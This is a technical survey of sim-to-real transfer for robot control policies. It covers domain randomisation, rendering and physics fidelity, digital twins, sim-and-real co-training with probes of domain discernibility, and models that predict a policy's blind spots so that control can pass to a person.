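OpenAI applied randomisation to physics in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). Its system, Dactyl, used a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. The simulator varied object sizes, masses, friction, joint damping, motor strength and sensor noise. On the real hand, the policy averaged 18.8 successes in a row out of a possible 50, with a median of 13. A policy trained without any randomisation averaged 1.1, and one trained with all but the physics randomisation had a median of 2. Each condition had only about ten trials and the results varied widely, but these differences are large.

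Choosing the ranges by hand is guesswork, so OpenAI automated it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Automatic domain randomisation starts with a single value for each setting. It periodically moves one setting to the edge of its current range and measures the policy's performance there. It widens the range if performance is high and narrows it if low, so the simulator becomes more varied as the policy improves.

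OpenAI compared automatic and hand-chosen randomisation ranges on the block task, training each policy for about two weeks. The policy with hand-chosen ranges scored slightly higher in simulation, averaging 42.5 successes in a row against 40.5 for the policy with automatic ranges. On the real hand it did much worse, averaging 2.7 against 13.3.

With the Rubik's cube, the policy from the longest training run completed half of a very hard sequence of moves in six of ten real trials and the whole sequence in two. A conventional algorithm chose the moves, and the learned policy only had to carry them out.

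### Theory and memory

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, compare the policy with the best average performance across the randomised simulators with the policy that would be best in the real environment. They assume the real environment is one of those the simulator can produce. Under this and some further conditions, the first policy's loss in total return relative to the second grows more slowly than the number of steps $H$, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. For example, if the total loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt H$, a task 100 times as long has a tenth of the loss per step.

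The result depends on whether the policy has memory. A policy that uses only the current observation can't distinguish a heavy load from a light one that looks the same, so it may lose a fixed amount of performance at every step. A policy that remembers its recent actions and their effects can detect that the load is slow to start moving and push harder.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) tested policies trained with randomised physics on a robot arm that pushed a puck to a target. A policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 real trials, and one without memory succeeded in 8 of 12. A policy trained without randomisation failed all ten trials. The benefit of randomisation is clear, but the difference between the policies with and without memory could be due to chance.

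The theorem is less reassuring about spurious features because it describes the best policy on average, which the training algorithm may not find. It also does not cover real environments outside the randomised set, and a fixed factor such as the wall sign would put the robot in one of these.

### Adding one variation at a time

The most detailed recent hardware evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who ran more than 10,000 real trials. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five two-armed tasks, such as stacking bowls and pressing a bell, then tested it on a real robot without using any real data from those tasks. (OpenVLA's original training used real demonstrations, so the policies had probably not learned from simulation alone.)

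They added one kind of variation at a time: background textures, lighting, distractors, table height by up to 3 cm in either direction, or camera position by up to 1 cm. Average real-world success across the five tasks was 7% with no variation and 38% with all five kinds. The table pools their counts over the tasks and gives success rates in per cent. Each figure for the plain scene is based on 120 trials and each of the others on 360.

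| Varied in training | Plain scene | New table texture | New lighting | Added distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Distractors | 13 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Lighting | 22 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Backgrounds | 23 | 17 | 17 | 8 |
| Camera position | 34 | 17 | 26 | 13 |
| Table height | 42 | 24 | 32 | 15 |
| All five | 51 | 38 | 45 | 25 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that spatial variation matters more than changes of appearance, and the rows for table height and camera position support this. But varying the table height raised success from 12% to 42% even in the plain scene, which had a white background, familiar objects and no distractors. Its main benefit therefore can't have been resistance to distracting backgrounds. Table height was a missing feature, in the sense used earlier. If every simulated table has the same height, a policy can learn to lower the gripper to a fixed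 height without judging the table's height from the image, and a small error in the height of the real table may then make it miss.

Each policy's relative drop in success from the plain scene shows how much it depended on appearance. Among the policies trained with one variation or none, the one trained with varied backgrounds kept 73% of its plain-scene success rate after the table texture changed, while the others kept between 48% and 58%. When distractors appeared, the policy trained with distractors kept 67%, and the others kept between 29% and 37%. Each of these two visual variations protected mainly against its own kind of change. The percentages for the weakest policies are rough because those policies succeeded so rarely, but the pattern is consistent.

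These losses probably occurred because a new texture made the image look unfamiliar. They don't prove that the policies had learned a spurious correlation, since the background never changed in the unvaried simulator and so could not have predicted which action was right.

How often the simulator redraws the background also matters. With 100 demonstrations and one random background for each, almost every background appears in only one demonstration, so a network can memorise which movements go with which background even though the pairing is random. Redrawing the background at every frame makes this much harder. This change raised average real-world success from 15% to 21%, and doing the same with camera position raised it from 21% to 27%. The gain for lighting was less than one percentage point.

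Jin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a version of the policy that had succeeded in 5.6% of real trials after imitation learning. Its real-world success rate rose to 33.4% after training in an unvaried simulator and to 42.8% after training with randomisation. Most of the gain came without visual variation, which is further evidence that many of the original failures had little to do with appearance.

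### When one variation harms another

Wang (2025, *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*) trained a small, low-cost arm in simulation to grasp a cube. The real arm succeeded in 28% of attempts without randomisation and 44% when the simulator had varied camera position, lighting, object colour and table height. Wang does not report the number of trials. Both figures would fit 25 trials each; if so, the difference is between 7 and 11 successes, which could easily arise by chance.

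Wang's simulator experiments are more informative. For six tasks, Wang trained policies with one kind of variation and tested them against the others. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Varied in training | New camera position | New lighting | New table texture | New table height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 56 | 12 | 50 |
| Camera position | 77 | 28 | 8 | 17 |
| Lighting | 24 | 76 | 16 | 53 |
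| Table texture | 28 | 45 | 75 | 39 |
| Table height | 16 | 63 | 18 | 73 |

The figures suggest that the variations do not reinforce each other, although Wang says they do. Each variation helped greatly against its own kind of change. In the other twelve comparisons, success fell in seven and never rose by more than 7 points.

In Wang's study, camera variation had the worst side effects, halving success under new lighting, but it helped in every scene that Jin and colleagues tested. The range of camera positions may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues moved the camera by at most 1 cm, about as far as it might shift when someone mounts it. Wang drew 100 positions from part of a sphere around the robot, so the policy had far fewer examples from any one viewpoint. The two studies also used different policies and tasks, and only Jin and colleagues tested these effects on a real robot.

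Newer generalist policies still lose much of their performance outside their training conditions. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark whose training data come from a simulated green booth with limited variation. The best of the four policies tested succeeded in 53.9% of trials in familiar conditions and 34.3% in new ones. Both figures come from simulation, and on some tasks the new conditions changed instructions and object positions as well as appearance.

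### Does rendering matter more than physics?

A developer with limited resources may have to choose between better images and better physics. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions Jin and colleagues' study of vision-language-action models, in which rendering fidelity mattered more than contact parameters, such as friction, when policies moved to a real robot without further training.

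Jin and colleagues used all five variations to train policies at three levels of rendering quality. Real-world success, averaged over the five tasks, was 38% with high-quality rendering, 30% with medium and 15% with low, which left out ray tracing (the simulation of individual light paths). With high-quality rendering but distorted physics, it was 30%. Distorting the physics therefore reduced success about as much as medium-quality rendering did, and less than low-quality rendering. Jin and colleagues call the improvement from medium to high quality marginal, but success at placing an empty cup rose from 23% to 41%.

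Distorting the physics and turning off ray tracing are changes with no common scale, so their sizes can't be matched. The distorted simulator had almost no gravity (0.05 m/s² instead of 9.81) and almost no friction (a coefficient of 0.001 instead of 0.5), and objects bounced more. Nobody would choose these values by mistake. Because gravity also changed, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of contact parameters.

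A policy trained almost without gravity did surprisingly well, perhaps partly because these policies learned by imitation, from successful demonstrations that showed where to move the robot's joints. Unrealistic physics affects such a policy mainly by changing how objects move in the demonstrations and which attempts succeed. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the simulated physics determines the reward for every action the policy tries. The effect of distorted physics also varied by task. Success fell from 12% to 3% when the robot had to strike a block with a hammer and from 24% to 12% when it had to pick up two bottles, but only from 63% to 59% when it stacked bowls.

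The claim therefore has some support for slow manipulation tasks learned by imitation. Applying it to walking robots or to a vehicle braking on a wet floor would be risky. Liu and colleagues themselves cite alongside it a co-training study that found policies more sensitive to physics than to appearance.

The rendering result also shows that randomising textures couldn't make up for low-quality rendering. The simulator drew its backgrounds from a library of 11,000 textures, but rendering quality was another factor that stayed fixed, so when it was low, every scene still lacked realistic shadows and reflected light.

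### Rebuilding the deployment scene

A developer can reconstruct the warehouse where the robot will work instead of trying to cover every possible warehouse. Yang and colleagues cite a result that policies trained on about 200 high-quality scenes were better than those trained on about 10,000 scenes generated by a program, so realism can sometimes make up for having fewer scenes.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds such a simulator from a single video. It separates the objects in the scene, generates a 3D model of each, estimates its position, mass and friction, and can add a photorealistic background. The result is a *digital twin*, a close copy of the real scene. It can also generate *digital cousins*, which change the objects, layout or task but preserve how the robot can use the objects. Cousins are a selective form of randomisation, because they vary the scene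 only in plausible ways.

A policy trained from scratch on simulated data put a real pot on a stove in 99% of trials. Another policy stacked dishes in 100% of trials, although it started from a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on real demonstrations. These rates are far higher than the 38% in the study by Jin and colleagues, but the robots, tasks and amounts of data all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that reconstruction works better than randomisation.

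The cousins help most when the real scene differs from the video. Adding object cousins raised the real robot's success rate with unfamiliar pots by 50 percentage points. When the robot had to put away a marker in new layouts, a policy trained only on the twin never succeeded, while one trained with layout cousins succeeded in 16% of trials. Training $\pi_{0.5}$ on simulated data for 13 tasks raised its real-world success rate on those tasks from 28% to about 45%, but its success rate on seven tasks without such data rose from 26% to at most 29%.

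A digital twin reconstructed from video keeps the spurious features of the real site. If every crossing in a warehouse is yellow, the twin's crossings will be yellow too, and a policy that brakes for yellow will work in both. It will fail in the real warehouse after the owner repaints the floor. Randomising the floor colour in simulation removes this correlation, so a developer can reconstruct the building and then vary the features that should not matter.

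### The price of wide ranges

Randomising the floor's colour doesn't change how the robot should drive, but randomising its friction does. On a level floor with friction coefficient $\mu$, a robot braking from speed $v$ needs a distance of at least $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If it must be able to stop within a distance $d$, its maximum safe speed is

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{2\mu g d}.$$

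To be able to stop within $d=5$ metres, a robot can drive at up to about 8.9 m/s on a dry floor with $\mu=0.8$ and 4.4 m/s on a wet one with $\mu=0.2$. A policy that can't sense friction and must be safe on both floors has to drive at 4.4 m/s everywhere, half the speed a dry floor would allow. Adding an icy floor with $\mu=0.05$ to the training range reduces the safe speed to 2.2 m/s, even if the real warehouse never freezes.

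Ordinary domain randomisation does not require safety on every floor, because it maximises an average. Suppose the return is the robot's speed in m/s minus a penalty $C$ whenever it fails to stop in time, and a fraction $q$ of simulated floors are wet. Driving fast earns $8.9-qC$ on average and driving slowly earns 4.4, so the policy slows down only if

$$C>\frac{4.4}{q}.$$

When half the floors are wet, a penalty of about 9 is enough, but when only 5% are wet, it must be almost 90. With a penalty of 50 in the second case, the policy would drive fast and fail to stop on every wet floor.

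A worst-case objective removes this dependence on how common wet floors are:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\xi}\ J_\xi(\pi).$$

Zhao and colleagues describe a related approach, robust reinforcement learning, which trains a policy against a bad or even adversarial model of the environment. In this example, training for the worst case makes the policy drive slowly whenever the penalty exceeds about 4.4, even if only one simulated floor in a million is wet. The robot can therefore end up driving slowly because of a hazard that exists only in simulation. Most developers optimise average performance instead, which can produce a policy that ignores rare hazards. With that objective, whether randomisation makes a robot too cautious depends on the penalties they set as well as on the randomisation ranges.

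A confidence score might not reveal this kind of caution. At 4.4 m/s the robot stops in time on both floors, so a confidence of nearly 100% would be accurate. The caution makes the robot slower, which a success rate doesn't measure either.

Direct measurements of excessive caution are hard to find, partly because experiments usually record whether the robot succeeded and seldom how much faster it could safely have gone. They do show that randomisation can make training slower or less successful. Dactyl's policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience with all its randomisations, compared with about three years without any. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a robot to open a drawer and found that the policy did worse in training as they widened the range of cabinet positions. The policy could have become too cautious, or the task could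 have become too varied to learn.

### Adapting the ranges or identifying the physics

One response is to fit the randomisation ranges to the real robot. Chebotar and colleagues ran the policy a few times on the robot, compared its movements with the simulated ones, and shifted the distribution of simulator settings to bring the two closer. They then retrained the policy and repeated the process. Automatic domain randomisation instead widens each range for as long as the policy performs well enough, whether or not the real world is that varied. This limits how far the settings can exceed what the policy can handle, but it wouldn't exclude icy floors from training if the policy had learned to handle them by driving slowly.

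A developer can also fit the simulator's physics to the real robot before training. Amano and Azumi (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, recorded a small electric vehicle as it drove a set of manoeuvres, replayed the same commands in simulation, and searched for the settings that best reproduced its path. The error in the simulated path fell from 0.85 m to 0.11 m on a figure-of-eight left out of the fitting. A policy trained in this simulator then steered the real vehicle around a cardboard box in a corridor, although it had been trained in a replica of that corridor.

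The fitted values aren't necessarily the true physical ones. The fit raised the sideways damping of the rear wheels from 1 to almost 35, and Amano and Azumi describe the fitted values as corrections to the simulator. They also estimated the vehicle's real position from the rotation of its wheels, which misses some of the sliding that the fit is meant to capture. Zhao and colleagues point out that a robot's physical properties vary with temperature, humidity and wear, so a single fit can also go out of date.

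Online identification estimates the physics while the robot is moving. In *RMA* (2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues first trained a walking policy that received a compact description of the simulated conditions, such as friction and load. Because a real robot can't measure those conditions directly, they then trained a second network to estimate the description from the robot's recent movements and commands. In simulated tests, the adaptive policy succeeded in about 74% of trials. A policy given the true description succeeded in 76%, and one trained on the same variety of conditions without identification succeeded in 62%. Identification therefore recovered most of the performance lost by not knowing the conditions, though the success rates don't show how much of that loss was due to caution.

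In the warehouse, a robot could brake briefly at 4.4 m/s and measure how quickly it slows. Full braking would reduce its speed by about 7.8 m/s every second on a dry floor and by about 2 m/s on a wet one, so a short test would tell the two apart. On a dry floor, it could then speed up to 8.9 m/s. But the test measures friction only where the robot has just been, and a crossing 5 metres ahead may have a puddle. To slow down in time, the robot would have to see the puddle, which it can't do if its training has taught it to ignore a shiny floor.

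## What probes show about policies that can tell simulation from reality

A developer who has a few real demonstrations can add them to the simulated ones, so that the policy sees camera images alongside the actions that worked in the real world. This approach, called co-training, minimises

$$\mathcal L=w\,\mathcal L_{\text{real}}+(1-w)\,\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}.$$

Each loss measures the error in predicting demonstrated actions, and the mixing ratio $w$ is the probability of drawing a training example from the real data. With $w=0$, the policy trains only on simulation data.

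Co-training on simulated and real data can greatly improve a policy's performance on real robots. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, using 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. Adding simulated data to the real demonstrations raised average success from 45% to 83%.

Researchers who looked inside successful co-trained policies found that the policies still encoded whether an image came from a renderer or a camera. According to *HyperSim* (2026), mixing the data encourages a policy to learn features that are invariant across the two domains, but this finding implies that invariance is not the whole explanation.

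### What a probe measures

To probe a policy for information about whether an observation is simulated or real, researchers freeze its weights and record its internal representation $z$ of both kinds of observation at some layer. They then train a small classifier to tell the two kinds apart from $z$ and test it on new observations. The classifier's accuracy measures domain discernibility.

If half the test observations are real, an accuracy of $A$ means that $z$ carries at least

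$$1+A\log_2 A+(1-A)\log_2(1-A)$$

bits of information about the domain. This is 0 when $A$ is 50%, the same as guessing, and 1 when $A$ is 100%. Low accuracy is less conclusive, because a more powerful classifier might find information that the probe missed.

A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the policy uses the information. In *BIFROST*, Deng and Hanna (2026) plotted the features that a standard image network extracted from two simulators' renderings of the same maze. The features formed a separate cluster for each simulator, although the network had been trained only to classify photographs, not to control a robot.

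A probe can also distinguish simulation from reality without detecting a difference in appearance. If a person demonstrates the task on the real robot and a planning program demonstrates it in simulation, objects may follow different paths in the two datasets. The probe could then identify the domain from an object's position. Testing the probe on simulated and real images of the same scene would rule this out.

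### Pushing a block with simulated and real data

The most detailed probing results come from a single task. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm push a T-shaped block across a table to a target position and orientation. The policy chose where to move the pushing tool next based on the tool's position and images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera. It was a diffusion policy, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a sequence of actions remains.

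The experiments included over 800 trials of more than 40 policies on the real robot, and more than 40,000 trials of another 200 policies in simulation. With 10 real demonstrations, the policy trained only on real data succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the best co-trained policy succeeded in 14. With 50, co-training raised success from 10 trials to 19. With 150, the policy trained only on real data already succeeded in all 20.

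The figures for co-training somewhat overstate its benefit, because each is the best result from eight combinations of mixing ratio and amount of simulated data. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, co-training helped at every mixing ratio Wei and colleagues tried.

They probed four of the real-world policies at the observation embedding, which summarises the images and tool position, and at the final activation, just before the output. The last column below gives the result of the formula above for the final activation, assuming equal numbers of simulated and real test observations. The paper does not report the actual proportion.

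| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Mixing ratio $w$ | Accuracy at observation embedding | Accuracy at final activation | Minimum information at final activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 0.75 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.18 bits |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.75 | 100% | 89% | 0.50 bits |
| 10 | 500 | 0.75 | 100% | 84% | 0.37 bits |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.005 | 100% | 93% | 0.63 bits |

The perfect scores at the observation embedding are unsurprising, since rendered and camera images look different. The scores at the final activation are more informative, because later layers could have discarded the information about the domain. Wei and colleagues conclude that these layers kept it because it helped to predict actions.

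That conclusion is plausible, but the probes alone can't establish it. The real demonstrations came from a person and the simulated ones from a near-optimal planner, so a policy that imitated both faithfully would act differently in the two domains. Its final activation would then reveal the domain, whether the actions differed because of the physics or the demonstrator's style. Wei and colleagues also probed too few policies to show that better ones distinguish the domains more clearly.

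Another analysis identified the training examples closest to each action that a policy took on the real robot. Most were real, although the training set contained ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones. But the measure of closeness included the observation embedding, which separated simulated from real observations perfectly, so real observations would tend to have real neighbours anyway.

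### Removing the visual gap

An experiment that changes how easily the policy can tell the domains apart gives stronger evidence than a probe. Wei and colleagues ran such an experiment, but used a second simulator in place of reality, so their results do not measure sim-to-real transfer. The second simulator had different lighting, shadows and physics, and a person provided its demonstrations. They trained each policy on 50 of those demonstrations and 2,000 from the original simulator, then tested it on the task in the second simulator.

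Making the two simulators look identical improved performance when their physics matched but slightly lowered the success rate when their physics differed. Giving the policy an explicit label, a pair of numbers identifying the simulator, reversed that drop.

Together, these results suggest that visual differences helped the policy by revealing which physics applied. A block that stops as soon as the tool stops needs different pushes from one that slides a little further. If the images look the same, the policy may be unable to tell which kind of push is right. The label provides this information directly, so the policy no longer needs to get it from the shadows.

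Developers still have reason to make their simulators look realistic, because larger visual differences generally reduced success. When Maddukuri and colleagues used a default position for the simulated camera instead of one close to the real camera's, success on real robots fell from 67% to 56% on one task and from 95% to 70% on another. Even the better-aligned images remained distinguishable from real ones, because the simulation left out the fisheye distortion of the humanoid's camera.

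### How close the representations should be

A policy that treated simulation and reality as entirely separate would gain nothing from simulated data. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, derive how the two should combine in a diffusion policy that fits its training data perfectly. At each step of removing noise, the policy moves a noisy action $a$ in the direction

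$$s(a,z)=\omega\,s_{\text{real}}(a,z)+(1-\omega)\,s_{\text{sim}}(a,z).$$

Here $s_{\text{real}}$ is the direction that the real data alone would give and $s_{\text{sim}}$ is the direction that the simulated data alone would give. The weight on the real data is

$$\omega=\frac{w\,p_{\text{real}}(a,z)}{w\,p_{\text{real}}(a,z)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{sim}}(a,z)},$$

where $p_{\text{real}}$ is large if the real dataset contains many examples with similar representations and actions, and $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the same for the simulated dataset. Each is an average over the $N_k$ examples in its dataset:

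$$p_k(a,z)=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i p(a\mid a_i)\,K(z,z_i),$$

where $K$ measures how similar the current representation $z$ is to the representation $z_i$ of a training example, and $p(a\mid a_i)$ is the probability that adding noise to that example's action would produce $a$.

Suppose a tenth of the training examples are real, so $w=0.1$, and the robot observes a real scene. If no simulated example has a similar representation, $p_{\text{sim}}=0$ and the real data get all the weight. Lei and colleagues call this arrangement *disjoint*. The policy can distinguish the real scene from simulation, but it learns nothing from the simulated data.

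If the simulated and real examples are equally close, the real data get only 10% of the weight. In this *overlapping* arrangement, the policy can't tell which set of actions applies, so it may choose an action that works only in simulation.

*Structured alignment* is the intermediate case, where similar situations have similar representations but the domains remain distinguishable. For example, if $p_{\text{sim}}$ is a hundredth of $p_{\text{real}}$, the real data get about 92% of the weight and the simulated data still contribute. Where the real demonstrations barely cover a situation, $p_{\text{real}}$ falls and the simulated data get more weight.

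A toy experiment produced all three patterns. Lei and colleagues trained a small diffusion network to map three input numbers to two outputs, using about 3,000 examples from one domain and 30 from the other. They aligned the domains along two of the inputs and varied the distance between them along the third.

When the domains were far apart, the network largely memorised the 30 target examples. When the domains overlapped, its predictions scattered between the two sets of answers. At an intermediate distance, it reproduced the target pattern accurately, even in a region with no target examples. Distance between the domains explained about 50% of the variation in error and the mixing ratio about 20%, though these shares depend on the ranges the experimenters chose.

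### Results with robot arms

Lei and colleagues then trained robot arms to fit a nut onto a peg, hang up a mug, and put a mug away in a drawer. Each task had 50 human demonstrations in the target domain, which was either a second simulator or the real world. Software generated about 3,000 simulated demonstrations from a separate set of human demonstrations, so demonstration style probably differed less between the two domains than in the block-pushing study.

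In most settings, policies were more successful when their representations of simulation and reality were closer, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Pushing the representations apart reduced average success in transfer between two simulators from 52% to 47%. But when the simulators differed only in physics, closer representations sometimes coincided with lower success. On two of the three tasks, success was also lower when the simulators differed only in physics than when they differed in both physics and visuals.

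A probe could identify the domain with nearly 100% accuracy in every setting. This complicates the explanation for the physics-only result, that similar appearance made it harder for the policy to tell the domains apart. If that explanation is right, those policies must have failed to make good use of domain information they contained. The probe was a two-layer network, which can extract information that the rest of the policy might not easily use.

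The probe separated representations from simulation and reality almost perfectly, even though the two sets seemed to overlap in two-dimensional plots. Overlap in such a plot is therefore weak evidence that a policy can't tell simulation from reality.

On the real robot, Lei and colleagues compared ordinary co-training with four alternatives. Optimal transport matches simulated representations to real ones so that the total difference between them is as small as possible, and training then reduces that difference. Adversarial alignment trains a discriminator, which is essentially a probe, to identify the domain while the policy's encoder learns to make the domains hard to tell apart. A third method adds an explicit domain label. Their own method combines the label with adversarial alignment of the rest of the representation.

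The table pools their counts over the three tasks and gives success rates in per cent. The column for the best mixing ratio uses whichever of three ratios worked best for each task and method, with 90 trials per figure. The other column includes all three ratios, with 270 trials per figure, so its figures don't depend on choosing a ratio after seeing the results.

| Method | Best mixing ratio | All three ratios |
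|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 28 | – |
| Ordinary co-training | 51 | 39 |
| Optimal transport | 48 | 39 |
| Adversarial alignment | 48 | 38 |
| Domain label | 51 | 40 |
| Label and adversarial alignment | 62 | 52 |
| The same, with blended predictions | 70 | 54 |

(The paper's text gives about 74% for the last method, but its counts come to 63 successes in 90 trials, or 70%.)

Neither alignment nor a label helped much alone, but together they raised success by 13 points over all three ratios, too large a gain to attribute to chance variation between trials. This fits the theory, since alignment lets the policy reuse simulated experience while the label still identifies the domain.

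The method in the last row averages two predictions while the robot runs, one made with the label "real" and one without a label, which gives simulated experience more influence. Wei and colleagues had tried the opposite in their two-simulator tests, exaggerating the difference between labelled and unlabelled predictions, and found no improvement over ordinary co-training.

### Forcing simulated and real representations together

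Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, report much better results with optimal transport. Their method matches a simulated example $i$ to a real example $j$ at a cost of

$$C_{ij}=\alpha_1\,d(z_i,z_j)+\alpha_2\,d(x_i,x_j),$$

where $z$ is the representation of the image and $x$ is the robot's own pose. Including the pose discourages matches between different stages of a task. The method can also leave examples unmatched, which matters because the 1,000 simulated demonstrations cover many situations missing from the 10 to 25 real ones.

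The tests used real robots, with object positions, shapes and textures that had appeared only in the simulated data. For policies that used camera images, average success was 40%, compared with 10% for ordinary co-training. For policies that used point clouds, which represent surfaces as sets of points in space, average success was 67%, compared with 50%. Individual success rates are multiples of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten trials.

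The different results for optimal transport need not conflict. Lei and colleagues left out the step that selects similar simulated and real trajectories for matching, and they did not focus on situations missing from the real data. Cheng and colleagues address only visual differences and chose slow grasping tasks in which they expected differences in physics to matter less. If the same action works in both simulation and reality, a policy performs nearly as well without information about which one it is in.

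Deng and Hanna try to align simulation and reality even when the physics differ. They record a real trajectory, set the simulator to the same starting position as far as sensors allow, and replay the same actions. A network then encodes the history of observations and actions in each domain. It learns to encode two histories similarly if they lead to similar rewards and next states. This extends bisimulation from a single environment to a pair. They then freeze the encoder and train a policy on top of it by reinforcement learning in simulation alone.

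The resulting policy pushed a T-shaped block to its target in 50% of trials on a low-cost real arm, compared with 33% for co-training by imitation and 42% for a method that corrects appearance and physics separately. These averages come from only three training runs, and the 8-point lead over the separate-correction method is about as large as the spread between runs.

One of Deng and Hanna's two-simulator experiments seems to contradict the finding that discernibility helps. A version of their method that aligned only the average predicted next state, and not the uncertainty around it, scored about half as well in the target simulator as the full method (0.13 against 0.25). They suggest that the encoder still represented the domain's identity in the uncertainty. They did not test this with a probe, but if they are right, transfer was worse when the domains could be told apart.

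A likely reason for the difference is that their policy never learned from target-domain actions. A co-trained policy was trained on real demonstrations, so it can use the fact that an image is real to select which demonstrations to follow. A policy trained by trial and error only in simulation has no real actions to select, so a representation that marks an observation as real mainly makes that observation unfamiliar.

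The alignment loss pairs simulated and real histories by time, so it keeps pulling them together even after they begin to call for different actions, for example when a gripper has grasped an object in reality but dropped it in simulation. Deng and Hanna acknowledge that the training signal is then actively harmful.

### When a cue is useful and when it is spurious

Suppose a warehouse robot learns from both simulated and real drives. The simulated robot can stop in 3 metres, but the real one needs 5 because its brakes are worn. With a crossing 4 metres ahead, the simulated robot should keep going for another metre, while the real one should already be braking. The real camera produces slightly blurred images. Blur has nothing to do with crossings, but a policy that brakes earlier when the image is blurred will stop in time in both domains.

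If someone then cleans the lens, the images become as sharp as the simulated ones and the policy may brake too late, even though neither the brakes nor the policy has changed. The blur was a useful cue while it accompanied worn brakes, but it became misleading once the two no longer occurred together.

An earlier section gave the condition for ignoring an irrelevant feature as $P(a\mid u,v)=P(a\mid u)$, where $u$ is the relevant part of the scene and $v$ is its appearance. With two kinds of physics, the condition needs another variable. If $e$ stands for the physics that applies, an ideal policy satisfies

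$$P(a\mid u,v,e)=P(a\mid u,e).$$

Once the policy has enough information to determine how well the brakes work, blur should make no difference. Without that information, blur is evidence about $e$, and ignoring it can make the policy worse. Whether an appearance cue is spurious therefore depends on which domains the policy will be used in and whether the cue corresponds to the same physics in all of them.

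An explicit label is more reliable than blur, because the developer knows that the robot is real whatever its images look like. But a label that records only whether the robot is real cannot distinguish worn brakes from new ones. The robot would still stop too early with new brakes and too late with even worse ones. Measuring the stopping distance directly would handle both cases.

A policy that can tell the domains apart can also take the shortcut described earlier for pooled datasets, in which the look of an image predicts the task. But good co-trained policies don't separate the domains completely. Maddukuri and colleagues removed the real demonstrations in which an object lay in the middle of the workspace but kept simulated ones covering that area. When they placed the object there in real trials, adding the simulated data raised success from 11% to 28% for the arm and from 43% to 100%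 for the humanoid.

### Policies that never see real data

These findings don't carry over directly to a policy trained only in simulation. A probe would probably still separate simulated from real observations, just as an ordinary image network separated two simulators. But the policy could not have learned that real-looking images require different actions. Any change in its behaviour on real images would come from unfamiliar input or from a chance resemblance to some simulated scene.

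Making the simulator look more realistic should therefore help such a policy, even if perfect realism can slightly harm a co-trained one. The rendering experiments in the previous section fit this prediction. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, policies trained only on simulated images never succeeded on the real robot, while those trained only on simulated point clouds succeeded in 48% of trials, though the tasks were partly different. Point clouds leave out colour and lighting, so simulated and real inputs can differ in fewer ways.

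Randomising the appearance of a simulator does not necessarily make up for the lack of real demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 21 table textures and 21 background textures to train $\pi_{0.5}$, a large pretrained policy, to pick up and place objects. Without real demonstrations of the task, the policy succeeded in 11% of real trials, compared with 72% for the same model fine-tuned only on real demonstrations. The real demonstrations showed the robot's actual movements as well as the actual scene, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was visual.

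The principle can still apply within a simulator. If the simulator varies floor friction, a policy benefits from any observation that reveals the current friction, including the floor's appearance if the simulator makes shiny floors slippery.

An experimenter could test whether a policy acts on the difference between simulated and real images by showing it one of each for the same scene and comparing its actions. A second test would keep the image the same but shift the policy's internal representation in the direction that the probe associates with "real". If the actions stayed the same in both tests, the policy would probably not be using the information that the probe found.

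## Handing control to a person: experiments on learned blind-spot models

None of the training methods described so far can prepare a robot for everything its simulator leaves out. The robot can still pass control to a person when its policy is likely to fail, if it can recognise those situations. One way to recognise them is to have a person correct the policy or demonstrate the task in the real world, then train a second model to predict where the policy goes wrong.

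### What counts as a blind spot

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learns to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, it should pull over for an ambulance, but its policy represents the road identically with or without one, so the car confidently keeps driving. More training in the same simulator wouldn't help, because it contains no ambulances.

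Let $o$ be what the policy observes, $S(o)$ the set of real states that all look like $o$ to it, and $\pi(o)$ the action it takes. The function $A(s,a)$ is 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in real state $s$, and 0 if it is acceptable. The observation $o$ is a blind spot if

$$\exists\, s\in S(o)\ \text{such that}\ A\left(s,\pi(o)\right)=1.$$

The policy receives the same observation on an empty road, where it should keep driving, as it does near an ambulance, where it should pull over. Because it can't distinguish the two, the observation is a blind spot. Retraining the policy to pull over for the ambulance would make it pull over on empty roads too, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and train a model to predict when to ask for help.

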